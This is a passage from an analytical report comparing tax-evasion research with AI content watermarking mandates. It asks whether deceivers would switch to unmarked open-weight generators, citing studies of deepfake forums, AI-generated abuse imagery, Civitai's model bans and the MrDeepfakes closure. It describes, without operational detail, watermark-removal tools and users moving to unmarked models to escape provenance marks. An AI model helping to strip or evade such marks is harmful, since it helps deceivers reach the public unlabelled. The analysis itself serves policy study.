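Reporting by a company's customers has worked better in Chile and Brazil. Chile relies on value-added tax (VAT). A company charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and pays the government the difference. A shop that buys a table from a joiner wants a receipt because it lowers the shop's tax bill, and the receipt is also evidence of the joiner's sale. The family that buys the table from the shop can't subtract anything, so it has less reason to ask for a receipt.

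Dina Pomeranz (2015) tested how much this paper trail matters in two experiments with the Chilean tax authority, covering more than 400,000 companies. In one, the authority warned randomly chosen companies by letter that they would be monitored more closely. The companies declared more tax, but the warning had less effect on reported sales to other businesses than on reported sales to consumers. This suggests that companies were already reporting many of their sales to other businesses because of the receipts.

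In the other experiment, the authority announced audits to companies chosen at random from those it suspected of evasion. Their suppliers then paid more tax too. A company that expects an audit wants receipts for everything it buys, so its suppliers can no longer hide those sales. The audit threat therefore spread compliance to suppliers instead of moving evasion to them. But Pomeranz varied the threat of an audit and not the paper trail, so the experiments don't directly show what happens when a country introduces a paper trail.

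The Brazilian state of São Paulo targeted evasion on final sales to consumers by paying shoppers to ask for receipts. Customers who gave their tax number at the till earned a small rebate and lottery tickets. They could check online whether the shop had reported the sale and complain if it hadn't. Joana Naritomi (2019) compared retailers with wholesalers, which sell mainly to businesses and so faced less scrutiny from shoppers. The programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21 per cent over four years.

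Retailers also reported higher expenses, as companies had in Ecuador, but these didn't cancel out the gain. Tax revenue rose by 9.3 per cent even after the state had paid for the rewards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other things could also have changed for retailers in those years. Still, the programme had an advantage over Ecuador's emails because it exposed a shop in São Paulo to thousands of potential informants every month it ran, whereas an Ecuadorian company could ignore a single email about a past year.

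### Bank deposits after the treaties of 2009

People with money abroad can respond to a reporting rule by moving the money to another country. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least twelve treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, almost a third of them with one another.

The treaties were weak to begin with, because a government could request information only about a specific person it already had good grounds to suspect. The United States made only 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The treaty network also had many gaps. Complete coverage would have taken around 11,000 treaties.

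*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) opens with a French case. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information, someone taped one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The tapes became public, and the money eventually went back to France.

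To see how common this was, the researchers used confidential figures on the deposits that residents of each country held in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that didn't. After a treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, French deposits in Swiss banks would typically fall by about 11 per cent. Some of these deposits belong to companies that aren't evading tax. If tax evaders own half, as the researchers assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 per cent.

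Most of this money appears to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in every haven with which it still had no treaty, but not in havens already covered. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion.

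The stable total doesn't prove that every evader who moved chose another haven, since people may also have declared accounts they left in place. Johannesen and Zucman looked for signs of this in Swiss data and found none, but couldn't rule it out elsewhere. Their data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks. Even so, the pattern is strong, and it meant a haven could profit from signing as few treaties as possible.

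### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

The United States made it expensive for foreign financial institutions to stay out of its reporting system. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires banks and other financial institutions abroad to report their American customers' accounts every year, without waiting for a request. If an institution refuses, anyone who pays it certain kinds of US income, such as dividends and interest, must withhold 30 per cent of the payment for the US government.

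A Singapore bank that receives $40 million a year in interest and dividends from the United States could lose $12 million by refusing to report its American customers, however few it has. Reporting those customers or turning them away would be far cheaper. Nearly every international bank needs access to American markets, so the US government didn't need the power to audit them. Almost all financial institutions agreed to cooperate, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026).

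The withholding tax punishes institutions that don't report, but it doesn't stop their customers from moving money into assets that no institution has to report. Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle (2020) estimated that investment from accounts in tax havens fell by between $57 billion and $78 billion after FATCA took effect. They also found signs that Americans had put more money into homes and art abroad, which FATCA doesn't cover.

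Other governments followed with the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew up in 2014. Banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances and investment income to the local tax authority, which sends the data to the customers' home countries once a year. Most countries began in 2017 or 2018, and 125 tax administrations were participating by 2025 (Parrinello, 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*). The CRS has no withholding tax. Countries must send data to receive it, which keeps out some poor countries that lack the means to collect it.

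Unlike the 2009 treaties, the CRS also brought in every large offshore centre within a short time, so evaders could no longer simply move their money to another haven. The main country that hasn't joined is the United States, the world's largest financial centre. It relies on FATCA, under which it sends some information abroad but less than the CRS requires. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) found that the CRS reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by more than a tenth, while deposits in the United States increased. These figures are only suggestive, because they don't show whose money moved or whether the owners had declared it, but they fit the earlier pattern of money moving to places that hadn't signed.

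### What happened to Danish money abroad

Denmark provides the best evidence on whether the CRS reduced evasion on balance. Boas and colleagues matched the reports that foreign banks sent to the Danish tax authority, about 650,000 a year, with the tax, wealth and bank transfer records of the whole population. They then estimated what had happened by 2019 to the wealth that Danes would have kept hidden if nothing had changed:

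| Outcome | Share of wealth that would have stayed hidden |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | about 40% |
| Owners left it abroad but declared it | about 20% |
| Owners still didn't declare it, but an audit could now find it | about 10% |
| The tax authority still couldn't see it | about 30% |

For the first row, the researchers compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in tax havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as wages from a foreign employer. The CRS gave nobody a reason to change the second kind. The two grew in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150 per cent relative to the others. For every krone that came back, the recipient's declared wealth rose by about one krone, which indicates that the money had been hidden before. The researchers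 found no such divergence in transfers from countries that aren't havens.

The second row reflects a tripling in the number of people who declared financial income from abroad, mostly from fairly small accounts. The third comes from audits of 543 people who had declared less income than their foreign banks reported. Scaling up the results to everyone with a gap of at least 5,000 kroner implies that 78 per cent of them had evaded tax. The very largest gaps were weaker evidence of evasion, since about half came from errors in the banks' reports or from taxpayers filling in the wrong box.

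Boas and colleagues add up the first three rows and conclude that the CRS cut the offshore tax gap by about 70 per cent. This is slightly too high, because the third row is wealth its owners still hadn't declared. Counting only what people brought home or declared gives 60 per cent. By either figure, the CRS did far better than the 2009 treaties.

The remaining 30 per cent should include both the money that moved into something the CRS doesn't cover and the money that never moved. The money that moved is therefore at most about 30 per cent of the wealth at stake, or 43 per cent of the amount that came into view (30 ÷ 70), and probably well below that.

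Reporting from abroad still works less well than reporting at home. Danes failed to declare at least 16 per cent of the interest and dividends that foreign banks reported, compared with less than 1 per cent of income reported by third parties in the earlier Danish audits. Some people may not have known about the new reports in 2019. Others may have noticed that the tax authority couldn't easily act on them, because the reports contained many errors and foreign dividends are complicated to tax.

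Some reports never arrived. The researchers identified about 20,000 people who must have had a foreign account, because they had moved money to or from it two years in a row. The tax authority could match only 48 per cent of them to a bank report. It normally matched 68 per cent of the reports it received, so poor matching explains part of the shortfall. After allowing for that, the researchers estimate that banks had failed to report about 30 per cent of these people, who held about 17 per cent of the group's foreign wealth. Denmark can't audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore loses no tax revenue if the bank doesn't report.

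The worldwide effect is less certain. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion fell by a factor of about three in ten years, but that estimate relies heavily on the Danish results. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries may gain less because they have less capacity to process the reports. Boas and colleagues report that more recent studies of France, South Africa and Colombia all point to large improvements. However, Parrinello reports that banks in havens disclose about 40 per cent less wealth under the CRS than independent estimates suggest foreigners hold there.

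### Where the remaining money can go

The CRS covers financial assets but not real estate, so property was the obvious place to move money. In *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025) used records of UK property purchases by foreign companies to show that some offshore investors did move money into property. Purchases rose among companies from havens whose clients came mainly from countries that adopted the CRS early, compared with companies from other havens.

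The size of this shift is uncertain. The EU Tax Observatory's *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, estimated it at £16 billion to £19 billion between 2013 and 2016. Parrinello gives a newer figure of about $45 billion, or 9 per cent of the money that left havens in those years, which is well above the earlier estimate at the exchange rates of the time. This figure covers only the UK, so the share that went into property worldwide must be higher. The earlier version extrapolated to a global share of about a quarter.

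Britain later made foreign companies that own property there disclose their real owners. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found that purchases through offshore companies then fell, even when the analysis excluded the havens that Russians favoured. It found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies instead, though some owners still managed to stay hidden.

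Other evaders keep their money in the bank but change who has to report it. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, used leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. According to Parrinello's summary of their results, the bank itself didn't have to report 81 per cent of the wealth that belonged to residents of CRS countries. The rules let it leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of which the client controls. A client who controls the reporting firm is in effect reporting on himself.

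People can also avoid being reported by holding their money through a company. Under the CRS, a bank must look for the real owners of a "passive" company, one that mainly holds investments, but not those of an "active" business. The customer declares which kind it is when opening the account. The bank is supposed to check, but it may not look very hard if it wants to keep the customer. Others buy citizenship in another country, sometimes for as little as $100,000, and use the new passport to get their bank to report to the wrong government.

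It is less clear whether evasion has moved into cryptocurrency. Tom Meling, Magne Mogstad and Arnstein Vestre (2024) matched trading data from Norway with individual tax returns and found that most owners of cryptocurrency didn't declare it properly. This was common even among investors whose exchanges send identifiable data to the tax authority. Most of them owed little tax, so pursuing them all would cost more than it raised. The study shows that crypto evasion is widespread, but not that the money came from bank accounts that the CRS had exposed. Many of these investors may never have hidden anything before. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchange data on crypto-assets, which should make it easier to find out whether the money moved.

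### What makes evasion move

The table compares the main reforms. Each study measured something different, so the shares show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Reform | Share stopped | Share moved | Ease of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador's emails about undeclared revenue | About 4% of the added revenue became taxable profit | Up to 96%, into higher costs | Very easy: enter a larger number on another line |
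| US reporting of card payments | No clear rise in net income among the businesses that reacted | Probably most, into higher expenses | Very easy, for the same reason |
| Receipt rewards in São Paulo | Tax revenue rose by 9.3% after rewards | Some, into higher expenses | Harder: many customers could expose a false report |
| Treaties with tax havens, 2009–2011 | Little or none that the data could show | Most of the deposits that left | Easy: transfer the money to a haven without a treaty |
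| Common Reporting Standard, Danish residents | 60%, plus 10% that audits could find | Unknown, at most 30% | Harder: every large haven takes part |
| Common Reporting Standard, UK property | Not measured | About 9% of the money that left havens | Slow and expensive |

The last column explains much of the other two. Imagine a family with $1 million in a secret account that earns $50,000 a year, on which it owes $20,000 in tax. If moving the account to another haven costs $3,000, the move pays for itself in about two months. If the only remaining option is to buy a house in London with $60,000 of taxes and fees, the tax savings take three years to cover them, and the family ends up with a house it may not want. When evasion becomes expensive or inconvenient enough, some people will decide to pay the tax. The figures are invented, but they show why a reform that leaves a gap can still reduce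 evasion if the gap is a poor substitute for what people had before.

Countries signed the 2009 treaties in pairs, one treaty at a time, so evaders always had somewhere else to move their money, and the havens that signed last benefited. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement among many countries would work better, and the Danish results support that conclusion.

Even a wide agreement depends on what those who file the reports stand to lose by not complying. Domestic banks fear their own regulator, and foreign banks feared the FATCA withholding tax, but a trust company owned by its client has little to fear. Parrinello cites research finding that the CRS raised repatriation by up to 73 per cent where havens enforced it strictly and had no effect where they enforced it weakly. The authority that receives the reports must also be able to act on them, which Ecuador's could not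 do.

The Danish study also gives a reason to doubt that the best-advised evaders always use the remaining loopholes. More than half of the extra money brought home belonged to the richest 0.1 per cent of Danes. Transfers from haven accounts held through companies or people in another haven, an arrangement evaders use to avoid detection, rose by about 500 per cent relative to ordinary payments. These people could afford good lawyers and had several legal loopholes available, but many brought the money home.

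## How far does the tax comparison hold for AI content?

In the tax studies, people moved their evasion elsewhere when that was easy and were more likely to pay when it was hard. This helps predict the effect of a provenance mandate only if marking AI content resembles reporting income in the relevant ways. No published work appears to have examined whether it does, so the argument below is new and no one has yet critiqued it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) draws a different comparison, with the wastewater tests that epidemiologists use to track a disease through a town without testing each resident.

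| Tax system | AI content | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | Person who uses a generator | Close |
| Employer or bank | Company that hosts the generator | Close for large companies, weaker for small or distant ones |
| Self-employed person paid in cash | Person who runs an open-weight model at home | Close: nobody else is in a position to report |
| Information report | Mark | Loose: a report names the taxpayer and the amount, while a mark usually shows only which generator made the file |
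| Tax authority | Platform or reader who checks | Loose: a platform can't fine anyone or demand their records |
| Audit | Forensic investigation of a file and the account that posted it | Loose: the investigator often doesn't know who made the file |

A tax evader who is caught owes the tax and often a penalty, but someone whose fake is found to carry a mark usually faces no fine. They just fail to fool people, and may lose an account. Marks therefore deter mainly by making a fake less likely to succeed, so they deter least where nobody checks for them.

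### The user carries the report

Employers and banks report income to both the taxpayer and the tax authority, and GAO finds that how accurately Americans declare their income closely tracks how much of it is reported this way. A worker can't hide wages by throwing away their own copy of the report, because the authority has another.

A mark has no second copy of this kind. It sits in the file, which the user can crop, screenshot or rewrite before anyone else sees it. There is also demand for tools that remove marks. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement about Claude, a tool on GitHub advertised as removing the watermark had collected more than ten thousand stars, which are similar to bookmarks. According to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody had published evidence that it worked.

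The nearest equivalent to a tax report would be a company's record of everything its generator produces, which platforms could query. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking methods, objects that such a record would need a lot of storage, require companies to coordinate, and could expose people's private conversations with a model. It also can't cover open-source models. China requires a service to keep logs when it leaves off a visible label, which is a small step in this direction, but the logs stay with the service.

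Even when a generator complies, its marks are therefore much easier to evade than tax on reported wages. Danes hid well under 1 per cent of the income that third parties had reported, but someone who wants to deceive can make a picture with a fully compliant generator and still publish it unmarked.

### Unmarked content comes with no declaration

A Danish decorator who takes cash still has a tax return, and an inspector can show that the income stated on it is false. Doing nothing can also count as stating an income. *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2018) explains that Norwegians, who get pre-filled returns as Danes do, must correct any errors, and that if they do nothing by the deadline, the return counts as filed.

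This gives a tax authority two statements to compare. It also helps the authority decide whom to check, since people with self-reported income are a known group, and in Denmark having such income was the best predictor of a corrected return. The absence of a mark on a photograph doesn't show how its owner made it. An enormous number of ordinary photographs are also unmarked, so a platform can't focus its checks on unmarked files the way an inspector can focus on the self-employed.

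China requires users to declare AI-generated posts, which partly supplies the missing declaration. Platforms compare the declaration with the file, much as a tax authority matches returns with employers' reports. If the platform finds no hidden label but the user has declared the content, it must tell viewers that the content is possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but a visible label or other evidence points to AI, the platform must call it suspected AI-generated content, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*.

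This should work when the person using an open-weight model is honest. If they are dishonest, the platform must again look for other evidence. The Chinese duty also applies only to people who post AI content, so a missing declaration could mean either that a photograph is real or that the poster is hiding its AI origin. Removing that ambiguity would require attaching provenance to all content, real or synthetic, which Susser and colleagues consider necessary before anyone could treat missing metadata as suspicious.

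### A generator company may gain by not marking

One reason employers report honestly is that any employee could expose a false report. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) adds an accounting reason. A firm's sales minus its purchases equal its wages plus its profit. If the government can see the sales and purchases, and taxes wages and profit at the same rate, a firm that hides 100 kroner of wages has to declare 100 kroner more profit and owes the same tax.

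Their theory also shows how large a firm must be for the risk of exposure to keep it honest. If each of *N* employees reveals the true books with probability *ε*, and the penalty is a share *θ* of the evaded tax, honesty pays when

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ *θ*/(1 + *θ*)

With a 1 per cent chance per employee and a penalty of 50 per cent, a firm needs about 110 employees before honesty is the better choice.

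Smaller firms do collude with their staff. Bjørneby and colleagues studied 2,462 Norwegian firms in trades such as restaurants, hairdressing and car repair. The tax administration chose some at random for unannounced visits, where inspectors compared the people present with the staff register. Firms in the audit group later reported 18 per cent more in wages and 22 per cent more employees than the control group, and the effect was stronger among the smallest firms. The accounting argument is also weaker in Norway, where the marginal tax rate was up to 47.2 per cent on wages and the rate on profit was 27 per cent. Hiding 100 kroner of wages could therefore save the firm and worker about 20 kroner between them, even if the firm declared every sale.

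A company that hosts a generator has no accounting reason to mark its output, and some customers would rather it didn't. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) argues that if users can move to a competitor that doesn't watermark, the company that does bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to other people. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues more generally that market pressure often discourages companies from building robust marks that outsiders can audit.

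The reaction to Claude's watermark gives an idea of how strong this pressure is. Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and Business Insider interviewed four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to find out they used AI. But Anthropic said that cancellations had not risen overall since the announcement. This is the company's own account and covers only the first few days, though a mass departure would have been hard to hide for long.

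The United Nations University points out that Anthropic also marks text for customers everywhere, which goes further than EU law requires. So at least one large company has decided that it can accept annoying some of its users.

Large hosted generators are also easier to check than employers. An employer's false wage report stays hidden in its books until an insider reveals it, but anyone with an account can ask an image generator for a picture and look for the mark, as researchers did with 50 generators in 2025. Text is harder to check because outsiders need the company's detector. A generator company could also turn off marking for a few valuable customers, and a tester with an ordinary account would never notice. Similarly, in one version of the model by Kleven and colleagues, where employees know only their own pay, a large firm does best by hiding the pay of a few top earners.

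A big company with European revenue to lose looks fairly similar to a big employer. A small host in a country without a mandate is closer to the Norwegian hairdresser, except that no inspector can visit. Someone who runs a model at home is usually also the person who wants the fake, so no one else is involved who could collude or expose the scheme.

### Switching costs less, and only once

A worker who wants unreported wages has to find an employer willing to pay cash. Bjørneby and colleagues note that undeclared work can also mean weaker social security rights and less access to credit. Moving offshore money out of reach of the Common Reporting Standard can mean buying a house with it.

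Switching to an unmarked generator mostly takes some disk space, a suitable computer and an evening. The loss of quality is usually modest, because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. The user can also keep using a hosted generator for everything except fakes.

Many people wouldn't bother to download a model. One former Claude customer, who works in public policy, was moving to Cursor and Grok, two other commercial products, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). If every popular hosted service marks its output, switching between them won't avoid the mark, and users will have to accept it or learn to run a model themselves.

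A simple calculation shows who would make the effort. Suppose a deceiver plans *n* fakes, each worth *B* if it works. A mark exposes a fake with probability *q*, and exposure costs the deceiver *L*. Switching costs *c*, once. If unmarked fakes always succeed, then

gain from staying = *n* × [(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *L*]

gain from moving = *n* × *B* − *c*

and giving up gains nothing.

Suppose an employee wants to fake one receipt for $50 and would lose $1,000 if the employer found out. The employee can use a hosted generator that marks its output, or spend $100 worth of time learning to run a model that doesn't. If the employer's software catches half of all marked receipts, the employee would lose $475 on average with the hosted generator and $50 with the unmarked model, and so doesn't fake the receipt. If the software catches only 1 per cent, the employee would gain about $40 on average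 with the hosted generator, and so uses it.

Suppose a fraudster has 200 such receipts to sell and nothing to lose from exposure. If half of the marked ones are caught, staying earns $5,000 and moving earns $9,900, so the fraudster moves, even though switching costs the same as it does for the employee.

If 100 employees like the first one and this one fraudster were the only deceivers, the mandate would stop 100 of the 101 people, but two-thirds of the fakes would still appear, all unmarked. Having to switch to a non-compliant generator deters people who deceive rarely far more than those who do it for a living. Tax has a milder version of the same problem, because only large evaders can justify the fixed costs of advisers and shell companies.

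### 95 per cent of images is not 95 per cent of harm

Every krone of tax is worth the same to the government. In Denmark, third parties report about 95 per cent of net income, so the government could tax nearly all income even if people hid all the rest. Full coverage would be better, but the most the government could lose is the tax on the remaining 5 per cent or so.

Unlike tax payments, AI images can't simply be added up, because a high overall marking rate can still leave most deceptive images unmarked. Suppose people make a million AI images, of which 1,000 are meant to deceive, and 95 per cent of the million carry a mark. If deceivers used the same tools as everyone else, 50 deceptive images would lack a mark. If they sought out unmarked tools, 800 might lack one, and the overall rate could still be 95 per cent because it depends mostly on the other 999,000 images. Some deceptive images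 also do more harm than others. A convincing picture of a minister taking a bribe, published the day before an election, could matter more than hundreds of fake receipts.

The ceiling does exist for a different use of marks. Susser and colleagues want to use watermarks to measure how much synthetic content appears on platforms such as music streaming services or scientific preprint sites, without relying on the verdict for any single item. With 95 per cent coverage, this measurement would be nearly right.

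### Following 1,000 deceptive items

The shares in this example are invented because no study has measured how many deceivers would switch. Before the mandate, people make 1,000 unmarked deceptive items. Of these, 700 come from generators that will have to mark their output and 300 from generators that never will.

After the mandate, the makers of 280 of the 700 carry on as before, and those items now carry a mark. Another 175 are never made, because their would-be makers decide the effort or the risk isn't worth it. The makers of the remaining 245 move to unmarked generators. In general,

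unmarked deceptive items = *U* + *d* × *C*

where *U* is the number that came from unmarked generators to begin with, *C* is the number from generators that must now mark, and *d* is the share of *C* that moves. Here the total is 300 + 0.35 × 700, or 545.

Unmarked deception across the whole internet would fall from 1,000 items to 545, which looks like a success for the mandate. But deceptive output from the originally unmarked generators would rise from 300 items to 545, an increase of 82 per cent, which looks as if the mandate had pushed deceivers out of reach. The share that moved, 35 per cent, is a little above the upper limit for Danish offshore wealth (about 30 per cent) and far below the 96 per cent that Ecuador's companies may have moved to another line of their tax returns.

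The result changes a good deal with the shares:

| Scenario | Stay and carry a mark | Never made | Move | Unmarked deception, from 1,000 | Deception from originally unmarked generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard | 420 | 210 | 70 | 370 | 300 to 370 |
| Main example | 280 | 175 | 245 | 545 | 300 to 545 |
| Switching is easy | 70 | 70 | 560 | 860 | 300 to 860 |
| Most deceivers had already left | 120 | 75 | 105 | 805 | 700 to 805 |

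If a marked fake counts as dealt with, isolation dominates whenever *d* is below one half, because more of the 700 items are marked or abandoned than moved. The mandate's effect also depends on how many items originally came from covered generators. The last row has the same *d* as the main example, but the mandate achieves much less because that number is only 300.

Counting every marked fake as dealt with is generous, because platforms labelled only 61 per cent of uploads from well-known generators in the September 2026 test of four social media sites. At that rate, about 109 of the 280 marked items in the main example would reach viewers without a label, bringing the total of unlabelled fakes to 654. If viewers also ignored the labels they did see, the only gain would be the 175 abandoned items, fewer than the 245 that relocated.

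In this arithmetic, a mandate can't increase the number of unmarked fakes, but it could make each one more harmful if it led people to trust unlabelled content more. If each did about 83 per cent more harm, 545 of them would do as much damage as the original 1,000. With easy switching and 860 unmarked fakes, an increase of about 16 per cent would be enough.

Any real estimate of *d* should also count items rather than people. The fraudster in the receipt example was only one of the 101 deceivers but made two-thirds of the fakes, so a survey of people could show that hardly anyone had switched even though most of the deception had moved.

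## Do people who misuse generators move to unmarked ones?

Nobody has measured how many people who misuse generators would switch to avoid marks. The closest evidence comes from studies of what happened after a website, company or legislature restricted some kind of AI misuse. Most of this evidence concerns sexual images of real people, which researchers have studied far more than fraud or political fakes.

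It also helps to know how much misuse comes from covered generators in the first place.

### Which generators people misuse

Open-weight models appear to produce most of the explicit fakes on forums that specialise in them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from one section of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. A commercial classifier attributed about 58 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion and Flux model families, and about 74 per cent of the videos to two Chinese open-weight families. The classifier can be wrong, and developers offer some models in these families only through their own servers, so the true open-weight shares could be lower.

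Many people start from a model that someone else has adapted to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found almost 35,000 such models available to download, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. The models had been downloaded just under 15 million times in total. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96 per cent targeted women.

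Yet a hosted service caused the scandal of early 2026. In December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit pictures on the social network X, where Grok replies to public posts. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok then made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is roughly 270,000 a day, compared with about 590 a day in the 4chan collection. "Sexualised" is a broader category than "explicit", and the 4chan figure includes only images that people chose to post in one place. Even so, a hosted tool inside a popular social network reached many people who would never have installed a model.

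Offenders who make child sexual abuse material more strongly prefer open-weight models. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice". The charity's analysts have seen forums warn members against hosted tools such as Grok's image generator, and ban people who try to use them, because a company might keep records that identify users.

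The Internet Watch Foundation counted 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Open-source video models became much more widely available that year, but the total also depends on where the foundation's analysts look, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

Some people try hosted services anyway. In 2025, the US centre that collects reports of child abuse material received over 30,000 reports of users attempting to generate it (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, *It Takes a Forum*, 2026). A company can report what its customers try to do, but nobody sends a report when an offender runs a model at home, so these figures can't show how offenders divide between hosted and local tools.

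No comparable breakdown seems to exist for fraud with cloned voices and faces. Victims of phone scams rarely have a recording to analyse, and a company can report only the fraud it finds among its own customers. Researchers have published detailed case studies of political deception, but apparently no one has counted cases by generator.

One indirect clue comes from *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which found 23,947 downloadable image models, counting copies and versions separately, that people had adapted for purposes that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. About 76 per cent were for sexual content, while only 58 models were for spam and deception and 20 for political misinformation. The last two counts probably understate how common deception is, because a general-purpose generator can make a fake receipt or a slanted news article without adaptation, and its filters may not flag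 the request as harmful. Fraudsters and propagandists have therefore had less reason to leave hosted generators than people who make sexual images have.

### When Civitai removed models

On 23 April 2025, Civitai introduced stricter content-safety requirements, and in May it banned models that depict real people.

The day after the April change, a large batch of harmful models from Civitai appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. Nearly half of all the models in Wang and colleagues' data that date from April 2025 arrived there on that day. The researchers describe this as a mass migration, but many of the models may only have been copied, since the archive collects models from other sites, where the originals may remain. Only 12 per cent of the harmful models on the archive had disappeared from their original sites by the end of May 2026. People also kept adding harmful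 models to Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April 2025 and 446 in May.

The ban on real people seems to have caused more trouble for users. In July 2025 someone on 4chan complained that members now had to make their own models of celebrities, and that models of two particular women could not be found. But *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation which found that about 5,000 deepfake models had moved to Hugging Face. That is about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though others may have moved to places the investigators didn't find.

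Medeiros and colleagues noticed that 4chan users mentioned models and related resources more often in July and August 2025, and suggest that the ban may have pushed this activity onto the forum. But the increase was brief, and their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no earlier level to compare it with.

It is unclear whether the total supply of these models shrank. Wang and colleagues' data, which run to May 2026, contain only 935 models of real people, compared with almost 35,000 in the earlier study. The ban may not account for all of this difference, because Wang and colleagues searched with about ten keywords for each type of harm and probably missed many models whose descriptions contained little more than a person's name.

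These researchers all counted models, not the pictures people made with them. Someone who downloaded a model before the ban can still use it, so the number of pictures could have stayed the same even if far fewer models were on offer. The models also moved from one sharing site to another, so their users had open-weight tools both before and after the bans. Civitai's bans show how hard it is to withdraw a model from circulation, but they don't show that people left marked generators for unmarked ones.

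### When MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest websites for sharing sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities. It opened a week after Reddit banned a community devoted to such deepfakes, and closed in early May 2025, when a company it relied on stopped providing service. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images without the consent of the person shown.

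Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure. For each forum, they combined activity in other pornographic sections into a weighted average that closely followed the deepfake section until late April. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after that date.

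| Forum and section | Posts per week compared with the estimate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | No |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | No |
| 4chan, requests | 3,294 more | Probably, but with only nine sections for comparison |

In the 4chan section, 86 per cent of sampled opening posts asked for fake sexual images. Website A, one of two forums the researchers left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors, gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected.

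Misuse on these forums therefore didn't fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mainly moved between platforms, but the size of the increase suggests that this wasn't the only cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts per week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, most of the new posts can't have come from its former users.

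Better generators could instead explain the growth. They would have increased activity in sections for AI fakes but not in those for ordinary pornography, so the synthetic control estimate of the effect of the law and the closure would have included that growth. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, weeks before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British one that took effect around then.

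MrDeepfakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, while most requests on 4chan seemed to target private people, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. The study is good evidence that the law and the closure did not reduce sharing on these three forums, at least in the first few months. It is much weaker evidence about how many people moved, and it doesn't record which generators they used.

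### A propaganda network that changed models

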